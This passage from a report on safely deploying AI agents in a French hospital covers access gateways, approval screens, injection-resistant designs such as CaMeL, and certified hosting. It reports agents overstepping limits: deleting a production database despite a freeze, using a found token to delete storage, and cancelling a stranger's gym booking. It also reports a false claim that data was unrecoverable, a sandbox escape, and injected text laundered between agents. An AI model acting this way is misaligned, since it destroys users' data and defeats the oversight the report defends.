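The hospital also has to block the indirect routes. An agent that cannot edit its own account could create a second account, issue itself a new access token (a string of characters that works like a password), or start another agent with wider rights. It could also edit the file that contains the gateway's rules. The hospital should store those rules where the agent's account cannot change them and have a second person review every change. ANSSI counts a new connection to an application among the privileged operations that need approval (R10), so connecting the agent to another system should go through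 the same review. ANSSI also recommends reviewing the access rights of generative AI tools regularly, for example every month (R35), because updates can widen them.

### What incidents show

Most public accounts of agents causing damage come from the people affected or from the companies whose products were involved. Three cases have enough detail to show what went wrong.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. SaaStr reports that after nine days the agent deleted the app's production database, which held live data on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

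According to Fortune (2025), the agent later wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and had been "panicking" when its queries came back empty. That explanation is weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible but false account of its own behaviour. The agent also wrote that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he then did.

The data was lost because the app used a single database for development and live data, and the agent could write to it. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr says that Replit's platform had no way to enforce it. A separate live database whose credentials the agent could not access would have prevented the loss. Replit has since made that change, and its documentation now states that the agent's sessions connect to the development database. To enforce a freeze, the platform would also have to withdraw the agent's permission to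 write.

The best documented case of 2026 happened in April at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. To do so, it searched the code and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task.

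The volume contained the production database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and relays the founder's statement that one call deleted both the database and its backups. But in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway recovered all the data.

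Abdelwahab identifies two causes. First, the token gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment. He concedes that the set-up process did not make clear which one to choose. Second, Railway's web dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used deleted them at once. A token limited to the test environment would have blocked the call, and a delay would have made the deletion easy to undo. Railway (2026) has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

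A gateway in front of the agent's official tools would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent accessed Railway directly with a token it had found. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set blocks every operation outside it, but an agent can still misuse the operations it allows, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

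The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described the third case on 11 August, a day after the broadcaster ABC reported it. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, a man named Andrew asked his agent to book a popular gym class, and it found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. When he was fourth on the waiting list for a class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place, as a test.

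Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, but the agent could not. According to the agent, the booking system checked whether users were allowed to make a reservation or join a waiting list, but not whether the booking they cancelled was their own. The removed customer would have had to rejoin at the back of the waiting list.

The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had in effect asked for this, since the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. But the ABC reports that the agent made the first cancellation before he asked. Either way, the booking system should have checked who owned the booking, because that check is the only safeguard that works against every user's agent. A gateway on Andrew's side could also have limited his agent to cancelling his own bookings.

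The agent removed a stranger from the list without asking, but later asked for approval before e-mailing the gym's software supplier about the flaw. This is a good reason not to let an agent decide which of its actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate warns organisations with online services that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and on a large scale. The hospital therefore has to expect patients' agents to use its appointment system, and should check its cancellation function for the same flaw.

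Other reports describe similar losses, including *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026), about a Swedish reality programme. None of the three cases above involved an attacker, and better access controls would have prevented them all. Prompt injection is harder to stop this way, because the attacker often wants to use a permission the agent needs for its work.

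### Designs that limit what injected text can do

The hospital can divide the work between an agent that reads and an agent that acts. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" with clear boundaries between them. The reading agent opens the e-mail but has no other tools. It passes only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount to the acting agent, which never sees the e-mail. An instruction hidden in the e-mail can still falsify a value, but it cannot reach the model that makes the tool calls. This only works if the fields are narrow, because a free-text field for "notes" would let the instruction through.

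Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern applies the same idea to two models inside one agent. The privileged model receives only the user's trusted request and selects the actions. The quarantined model processes the untrusted content and has no access to privileged tools. The pattern prevents injected text from determining which actions the agent takes, but the text can still influence the data those actions use.

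CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also protects the data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each call, it checks the operation, its arguments and their labels against a policy, then allows or denies the call.

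Suppose a clerk asks the agent to match the day's invoices with their orders. The privileged model writes the plan before anyone opens an invoice, so the plan contains no step that changes bank details, and instructions in an invoice's small print cannot add one. If the plan includes a payment, a policy can require the account number to come from the supplier register and deny the call if it came from an e-mail.

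Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), almost no attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo, and performance on the tasks was comparable.

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether the protection holds when several agents work together. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, with one orchestrator assigning the work, and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL separately.

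In all the remaining attacks, the orchestrator's privileged model never received the malicious text, but the orchestrator pasted it into an instruction to another agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that, under a mild assumption, running CaMeL in each agent cannot by itself protect a system of several agents if any tool returns untrusted data. This is because there is always some legitimate request that leads one agent to put such data into another's instructions.

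Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. Its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the attacks tried against it succeeded. A hospital that divides its billing work among several agents needs the same separation.

The averages hide large differences between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The low rates are not evidence that the newest models can do without this protection, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests with adaptive attacks in which every frontier model failed at least sometimes.

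These designs also make agents less useful. AssetOpsBench is a separate benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four agents. On the 112 tasks that were possible to complete, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models. This is a greater loss than "comparable performance" suggests, although this is a different benchmark.

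Much of the loss comes from planning in advance. The privileged model has to write its plan before it sees the data, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns and handles unexpected results badly. The design suits matching invoices with orders, but not "deal with whatever is in the inbox", because the right next step there depends on what each patient has written. The hospital could use a CaMeL-style agent for the invoices and leave the other letters to a clerk, or to an agent that only drafts replies.

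Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's policies, so their experiments tested whether injected text could add an action, but not whether it could alter a value in an action already planned. This gap is important because altering a value is the more obvious attack on a hospital that pays suppliers. If the agent copies the account number from the invoice, a fraudster can redirect the payment by changing that number, without a hidden instruction.

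The hospital can prevent this without CaMeL by designing the payment operation so that the agent supplies only an invoice number. The gateway then takes the supplier and the amount from the approved order, and the account number from the supplier register. An e-mail cannot redirect the payment unless someone has already changed the register.

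## Making human approval work

When the policy gateway holds a tool call, somebody has to decide whether to let it run. That person can exercise the discernment ANSSI hopes for only if the request shows what the call will do and they have the time and authority to refuse it.

### What the approver should see

In the fraudulent invoice case, the agent asks to change a supplier's account number and may add a summary such as "routine update, as the supplier requested". If the invoice has misled the model, the summary will probably mislead the clerk too. The gateway should omit the summary and build its own description from the tool call and the hospital's records. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations,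 because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision.

A request to the accounts office might look like this:

```
Action       Change the bank account of supplier 4471
Old account  FR76 ... 0184, in use since March 2021
New account  LT12 ... 7730
Source       E-mail from outside the hospital, 09:14 today
Session      An accounts clerk asked: "Process today's invoices"
Effect       Friday's payment of 18,400 euros goes to the new account
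Undoing it   Easy before Friday, unlikely afterwards
Check        Call the supplier on the number in the register
Expires      13:20 today; without an approval, nothing changes

[Refuse]     [Approve this change only]
```

The line that gives the source is the most useful one here because it shows that the new account number came from an outside e-mail, while the employee asked only for invoice processing. The clerk also needs the exact account number to check it with the supplier.

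Prompts often lack this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31 of the reports the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer.

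In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. They divided 80 volunteers among four screens and gave each person 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
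|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to a statement of the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain, because the statistical interval for that step includes no effect. The study was exploratory, and its volunteers saw far more bad requests than a hospital clerk would, which probably made them more suspicious. Even so, when using the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

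Showing the approver a request's exact arguments is not always enough. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent later asks to send that auditor a file, and both the tool and the recipient are permitted. But the agent built the file from raw invoice rows after reading a malicious note. The approver can catch this only if the screen shows what went into the file. Where the connection ran through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the linked screen, the same number as with the log.

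### Who decides, and what the decision covers

The approver must be able to refuse a request without asking the project team, know enough about the work to recognise a bad request, and have time to check carefully. If a manager judges clerks by the number of invoices they clear, for example, careful checking will count against them. The employee who started the agent's session should not approve its critical actions, because a colleague is more likely to question them.

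Each approval should cover one action. OpenAI lets users of Codex, its coding agent, approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Session-long approval saves time on harmless commands, but for changes to bank details it would let through account numbers that nobody has seen. The hospital should therefore not offer it for critical actions.

An approval also needs an expiry time because circumstances can change before it is used. A supplier might call at noon to report that someone has broken into its mailbox, which would make an unused approval from that morning dangerous. The gateway's rule sets a limit of four hours, which fits within a working day. The system must treat an unanswered request as refused. Otherwise an attacker could send the invoice on a Friday evening and wait for automatic approval.

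Users should also be able to rule out a whole approach, not just deny a single action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. Otherwise, an agent may keep proposing slight variations until a tired clerk accepts one. Claude Code limits such repetition by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Two approvers make sense where one person's mistake or dishonesty could cause a loss that the hospital cannot recover or afford. Examples are changing a major supplier's bank details and deleting records in bulk. If each approver independently misses 30% of harmful requests, only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. But if the second approver trusts the first one's signature, close to 30% still get through. The second person should therefore decide without seeing the first decision, and preferably check different evidence. For example, one could compare the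 invoice with the order while the other calls the supplier.

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a reason from their work at OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Developers optimise an agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The agent must therefore have no way to remove an approval step, but it may ask for approvals that the rules don't require. ASD's ACSC and its partners want agents to stop and turn to a person when they are uncertain.

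### How readily people approve

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the other forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

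The experimenters invented the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the percentages don't transfer to an accounts office. But the clerk faces a similar sequence, because a billing agent that has made good requests for months has earned the same kind of trust before its first bad one.

Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than no advice did. It also reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is hard to check. Explanations do not consistently help, according to the review, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. These findings are a further reason to leave the agent's reasoning off the clerk's screen and to put the supplier's telephone number within easy reach.

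Not every study finds such deference. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes, but could hardly tell the notes of doctors with the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not test whether doctors catch the chatbot's mistakes.

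Developers of coding agents have much larger records of how people respond to approval requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; an earlier figure from the company was 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were harmful. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when the question seems worth their attention.

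Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which in practice permits any Python program.

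Anthropic also tested attention directly by having 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and replacing one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was comparing people with a product it sells, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. A clerk who would have to explain a missing 18,400 euros has more reason to look. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, since they were the same throughout, and the decline fits the usual account of approval fatigue.

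### The hospital's arithmetic

Suppose the hospital sends a clerk every tool call that could have any effect, which comes to 120 requests a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes four hours a day. Over 250 working days, the clerk sees 30,000 requests. If one in 1,000 is harmful, a clerk who misses 30% of the harmful requests approves nine of the 30 that arrive each year.

The 30% miss rate is an assumption, and probably an optimistic one. It is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured with their two best screens. If reviewers missed 86.4%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, about 26 of the 30 would get through.

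Now suppose that only the critical tenth needs approval. The clerk receives 12 requests a day and spends 24 minutes on them. If the hospital has classified its operations well, all 30 harmful requests are among the 3,000 critical requests. But a clerk who still misses 30% will let nine through. Shortening the queue saves the clerk more than three and a half hours a day but doesn't prevent any more harm.

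The gain comes from using part of that time for better checks. At ten minutes each, the 12 requests take two hours, which is enough to compare documents and call a supplier. If this lowers the miss rate to 10%, three harmful actions a year get through. The result depends heavily on the classification. If six of the 30 harmful requests belong to operations that the hospital wrongly considered harmless, all six run without review. Reviewers also miss 10% of the other 24, which brings the total to 8.4 and removes most of the gain.

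People may review a short queue more carefully, but this is less certain than it seems. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that they do, using two imaginary systems, one that sends a reviewer five requests a day and another that sends five hundred. In this example, the reviewer of the busier system is clicking by habit by the three-hundredth harmless request and approves the malicious one. The decline that Anthropic measured supports the argument.

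Yan (2026) found contrary evidence in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action separately. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among the people who set them. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran, 133 had a person's approval.

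With so few prompts, fatigue is unlikely to explain either group's behaviour, and the two designs differed in several ways. But the study gives reason to doubt that a clerk with 12 requests will examine each one. The request has to prompt a specific check, such as the telephone call, and the hospital has to allow time for it. Yan's results also support letting the hospital's designers, rather than each clerk, decide which actions are never available.

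### Must a person approve every critical action?

ANSSI's guide rules out critical actions without human validation (R9). This rule is easy to state and to check, but the guide does not say how many requests one person can validate properly.

ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest requiring agreement among agents when the stakes are moderate, and they want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. At the hospital, two agents could separately compare an invoice with its order before the clerk receives the payment request. If they disagree, the gateway refuses the payment, which shortens the clerk's queue. If they agree, the hospital should not tell the clerk before the clerk decides, because people tend to follow such recommendations.

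The Australian government's own standard gives its agencies more freedom. In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which oversees the government's use of technology, announced an addition on agents to its AI technical standard. It accepts either a human-in-the-loop model, in which people take part in the decisions, or a human-on-the-loop model, in which the system runs autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed. Authorised staff can pause or stop the system.

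Supervision of this kind suits actions that cause harm slowly or that staff can reverse. A supervisor who notices a series of faulty small refunds can stop the rest, and the daily cap limits the amount already refunded. With supplier payments, a supervisor who notices the first wrong transfer is too late to prevent it. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Under the Australian standard, agencies should enable human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions and maintain approvals for high-impact tools, so the standard is closer to R9 than the phrase "on the loop" suggests.

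Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues against a general approval requirement. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company concedes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, and that the change may be slower in other fields. This caveat applies to actions such as bank transfers, which cannot be tested and then undone.

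Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model handle much of the approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for most of its individual and team plans. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, examines actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. The agent stayed inside the sandbox for 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewing model, which denied seven. The agent found a safer route for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas under manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

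Automated reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases of the same kind, but human and automated attackers misled it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say it should not be treated as a guarantee of security.

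For routine actions, this evidence favours an automated check over a person who has already clicked through fifty prompts, but it does not settle the question for critical actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. In its *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer who uses automated review for all his coding goes back to checking each action when the work affects other teams. ANSSI does not ask for validation of non-critical actions. The two sides therefore disagree less about payments than their general statements suggest.

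The hospital can combine the two by letting an automated reviewer refuse a payment but never approve one. In Anthropic's data, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that the automated reviewer allowed, so adding their refusals to the reviewer's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A clerk who only reads the screen may add as little, but calling the supplier brings in information that neither the agent nor its reviewer has.

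### When seconds count

The need for speed is a more serious objection in cyber defence. An intruder who uses agents can move through a network in minutes, and a defensive agent that has to wait for an administrator may act too late. Human supervision of a running system does not solve this either, because the supervisor is no faster than the approver.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, along with live monitoring and a way to halt the agent, although it expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It took this position on 24 July, after a test in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to leave their test environment and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test.

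This reply leaves open what should happen when no approver answers at three in the morning. The hospital could reasonably let the defensive agent take a few narrow, reversible measures unattended, such as disconnecting one office computer for an hour. Disconnecting the server that holds patient records should still need a person, because it could interrupt care and an attacker might trigger it on purpose. A literal reading of R9 would be stricter, since ANSSI counts network reconfiguration as critical, and the hospital would have to justify the exception in writing. The same reasoning does not support unattended payments, because a supplier can nearly always wait until the accounts office opens.

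### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. CIANum's *Les intelligences artificielles à l'heure de la vague agentique* (2026), a note from a French advisory council, points out that the Act has no explicit provisions on agents but its general rules can apply to them. An agent that only pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, but one that helped a public hospital decide who is entitled to care might well be.

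Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
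- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The article does not require a person to approve each action in advance, so a supervised system can comply if the supervision works. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can waive this for some police, border and asylum work.

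Article 14 and R9 therefore require different things. A hospital with an approval button for every payment but no way to stop the agent would comply with R9, but not with Article 14 if the agent were high-risk. A well-supervised agent with a stop button could meet Article 14 while paying suppliers without human approval, which R9 forbids. The Act also requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk with two minutes per request and no power to refuse would not meet this requirement.

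## Choosing certified hosting for sensitive data

Even if a clerk checks payments carefully, an intruder or a foreign court may still obtain patient files from the server where the agent runs. ANSSI therefore recommends that an AI system's hosting match the project's security needs, especially confidentiality and integrity, in every phase from training to everyday use (R11). It considers a model as sensitive as its training data, so if the hospital trains a model on its billing letters, that model needs the same protection as the letters.

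R14 covers the public cloud, which ANSSI defines as internet hosting shared by several customers. It recommends a SecNumCloud service if any one of three conditions is met: the data is sensitive, the AI system's impact on the business is critical, or its users are not trusted. The billing agent meets the first condition because it reads patient files, and probably the second, since a hospital that cannot bill or pay suppliers will soon be in difficulty. The third is less clear because the clerks who use the agent are trusted, but anyone who writes to its inbox can also influence it.

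### From the data to the certificate

The hospital should first identify the data the agent handles, because the data determines which laws apply. This includes patients' names, billing codes that can reveal a treatment, suppliers' bank details, and e-mails that may contain anything. Copies of this data in the clerks' questions, the agent's answers, the backups and the logs are just as sensitive.

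The next step is to find the law that governs each kind of data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all the personal data. French law also requires outside companies that host health data to be certified, and it has separate rules for the state and for operators of vital importance, the organisations the state considers indispensable, which may include a large hospital. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026 that any critical system these operators host in the cloud must be on a SecNumCloud service (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

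The hospital should choose where to run the agent only after that. Its own servers give it the most control, but it has to buy the graphics processors (GPUs) and guard, patch and back up the machines. In a private cloud, a provider reserves machines for one customer. Sharing machines with other customers in a public cloud usually costs less and makes it easier to add capacity. ANSSI's recommendations on cloud hosting base the choice on the type of system, the sensitivity of the data and the level of threat. ANSSI also warns that clouds attract attackers because they concentrate many customers' data and share administration tools.

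Although R14 mentions only the public cloud, a private cloud offers no better protection from a foreign court order if a foreign company runs it. The hospital's own servers don't automatically satisfy R11 either. A hospital with unpatched servers and nobody on duty at night may protect its files less well than a good provider would.

The last step is to check that the certificate covers the specific service being bought, since a provider may have only some of its services qualified. *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* (Boero, 2026) reports that the telecoms company Free Pro has obtained SecNumCloud qualification for its private cloud, Dedicated Secure Cloud. A hospital that bought a different Free Pro service would not be covered by that qualification. It should check the exact name of the service, the version of the standard and the expiry date against the official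 list, and make sure that the certificate covers every component that handles sensitive data.

### What SecNumCloud requires

The current standard is version 3.2, which ANSSI published in March 2022. Strubel told the inquiry that the standard has 1,200 control points. Many concern ordinary security, such as encryption, access rights, separate networks and backups. Version 3.2 mainly added protection against non-European law.

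The best-known example of such a law is the American Cloud Act, under which US authorities can order a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Europe. ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) responds with rules on who owns the provider, where it works and whom it depends on:

- The provider's registered office, central administration and main establishment must be in the EU.
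- Companies based outside the EU may not hold more than 24% of its capital or votes individually, or more than 39% together. They may not have a veto or appoint most of its board.
- The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU, and administer and supervise the service from there. The same applies to technical data such as logs and administrators' identities.
- A supplier that is based outside the EU, or that a non-EU company controls, must have no technical means of obtaining the data.
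- The provider must be able to keep the service running without such a supplier, using its own skills or services available from at least two other companies, unless the supplier is itself qualified.

A provider must meet both ownership limits. If two American funds each held 20% of a provider, each would be under the individual limit, but their combined 40% would disqualify it.

As an exception, the provider may offer customer support from outside the EU if it lists the operations concerned and controls access from within the EU. The hospital should ask for that list.

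The standard also requires the contract to let the hospital leave without penalty if the service loses its qualification, and recover all its data in a documented format, including data the service produced from the hospital's files or actions. That should cover the agent's drafts and logs. When the contract ends, the provider must securely erase everything after giving 21 days' notice. It must also report any change that could affect its protection against foreign law within one month.

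Strubel disagrees with cloud companies that argue encryption makes the ownership rules unnecessary. Strubel's reason is that a cloud service has to decrypt data to process it, so the key must be in the cloud beside the data, where the provider can reach it. The billing agent has this problem, since a model cannot summarise an invoice that is still encrypted. Confidential computing uses special hardware to shield data from the provider during processing, but Strubel considers it neither reliable nor general enough yet.

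Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that SecNumCloud does not protect data against the cloud operator, but relies on the operator to protect the data against others. SecNumCloud also does not make the agent itself safe. If a malicious invoice misleads the billing agent, a qualified cloud will still run the resulting tool call. Strubel said that no method can yet give AI systems security guarantees comparable to those for conventional software.

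### Who assesses a provider, and how long it takes

An independent assessment centre examines the provider, and ANSSI decides whether to grant certification. LSTI, one of these centres, describes the process in *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*. The first of its four milestones is ANSSI's acceptance of the application. The centre writes an evaluation plan for ANSSI to approve. It then checks the service against a detailed grid and sends ANSSI its findings, the evidence and any failures to comply. ANSSI has made the grid public, so providers can assess themselves before they apply.

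Qualification can be slow. At the hearing, a member of parliament spoke of six months to qualify a new service, but Free Pro needed more than two years, according to Boero. After qualification, any major change to the service requires a new independent review, including penetration tests on the customers' administration interfaces. A provider adding a language model service may therefore have to wait before offering it as qualified.

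### HDS, the certificate for health data

Anyone who hosts personal health data from patient care on behalf of the patient, or of the organisation that collected it, must have HDS certification. A hospital that keeps its own patients' files on its own servers does not need it, but an outside company that hosts them does. A hospital that hosts files for neighbouring hospitals may also need it.

The certificate covers up to six activities:

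1. providing and maintaining the physical site;
2. providing and maintaining the hardware;
3. providing and maintaining the virtual infrastructure;
4. providing and maintaining the platform on which applications run;
5. administering and operating the information system that contains the health data;
6. backing up the health data.

A provider can be certified for some of these and not others. A data centre certified for the first two, for instance, can house the hospital's machines, but the company that operates the agent's software on them needs its own certificate for that work. An accredited certification body carries out the audits, which build on ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

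The current version dates from a ministerial order of April 2024, and hosts with older certificates had until May 2026 to comply. This version requires hosting within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and documented safeguards if anyone can access the data from elsewhere. A decree in March 2026 added rules on storage to the public health code. According to AP-HP's *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026), a summary by the Paris public hospital group, hosts must also tell current and potential clients how they address the risk of data being transferred to countries outside the EU or accessed by them without authorisation. The last provisions took effect in September.

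HDS therefore gives the hospital information about foreign access but doesn't exclude providers subject to foreign law. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, HDS lacks SecNumCloud's rules on shareholding and governance, so an HDS host does not automatically meet the SecNumCloud standard. A SecNumCloud service may also lack an HDS certificate.

### The French state's rules

In July 2021 the French prime minister issued a circular known as "Cloud au centre" ("cloud at the centre"), which made the cloud the default for the state's new digital projects. ANSSI explains that under this doctrine, administrations must use SecNumCloud services to host data classed as sensitive. This requirement is rule R9 of the circular, which is unrelated to ANSSI's own R9 on critical actions. In its AI guide, ANSSI reminds administrations that the rule also applies to their AI systems.

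The SREN law of May 2024, on securing and regulating the digital space, put this policy into legislation. Article 31 covers particularly sensitive data that state administrations, their operators and certain public interest groups entrust to a private cloud company. The government had six months to specify the criteria by decree (Duby-Muller, Boucard and colleagues, 2026, *Amendement n° 20*), but took almost two years. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services*, the decree took effect on 17 April 2026 and covers six public interest groups, including the digital health agency.

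Boero (2026) reports in *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* that an order from the prime minister in August 2026 then made SecNumCloud 3.2 compulsory for this data. Under the law, the "cloud privé" mentioned in news coverage is a cloud that a private company runs, whether or not customers share the machines. An administration that had already begun a project when the rules took effect can ask for a temporary exemption.

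An ordinary public hospital is probably outside article 31, because it is not a state administration and is not normally on the list of state operators. Its lawyers should confirm this and watch for changes. In 2026 parliament was considering a bill to extend the duty to local public bodies, and a committee report from the Assemblée nationale proposed widening the range of bodies covered and the definition of sensitive data.

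### The Health Data Hub

The longest dispute over these rules concerns the Health Data Hub, a public body that gives researchers access to French health data. In 2019, the government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud to host it, without holding a competitive tender. As Marchandon reported for Reuters, the CNIL refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset because of the reach of American law.

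In a written question to the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament said the health minister had promised in 2020 to deliver a new solution within 18 months. The member also criticised the CNIL for accepting Microsoft as a host in December 2023. That decision authorised one data warehouse for three years, not the full dataset, so it does not contradict the earlier refusal.

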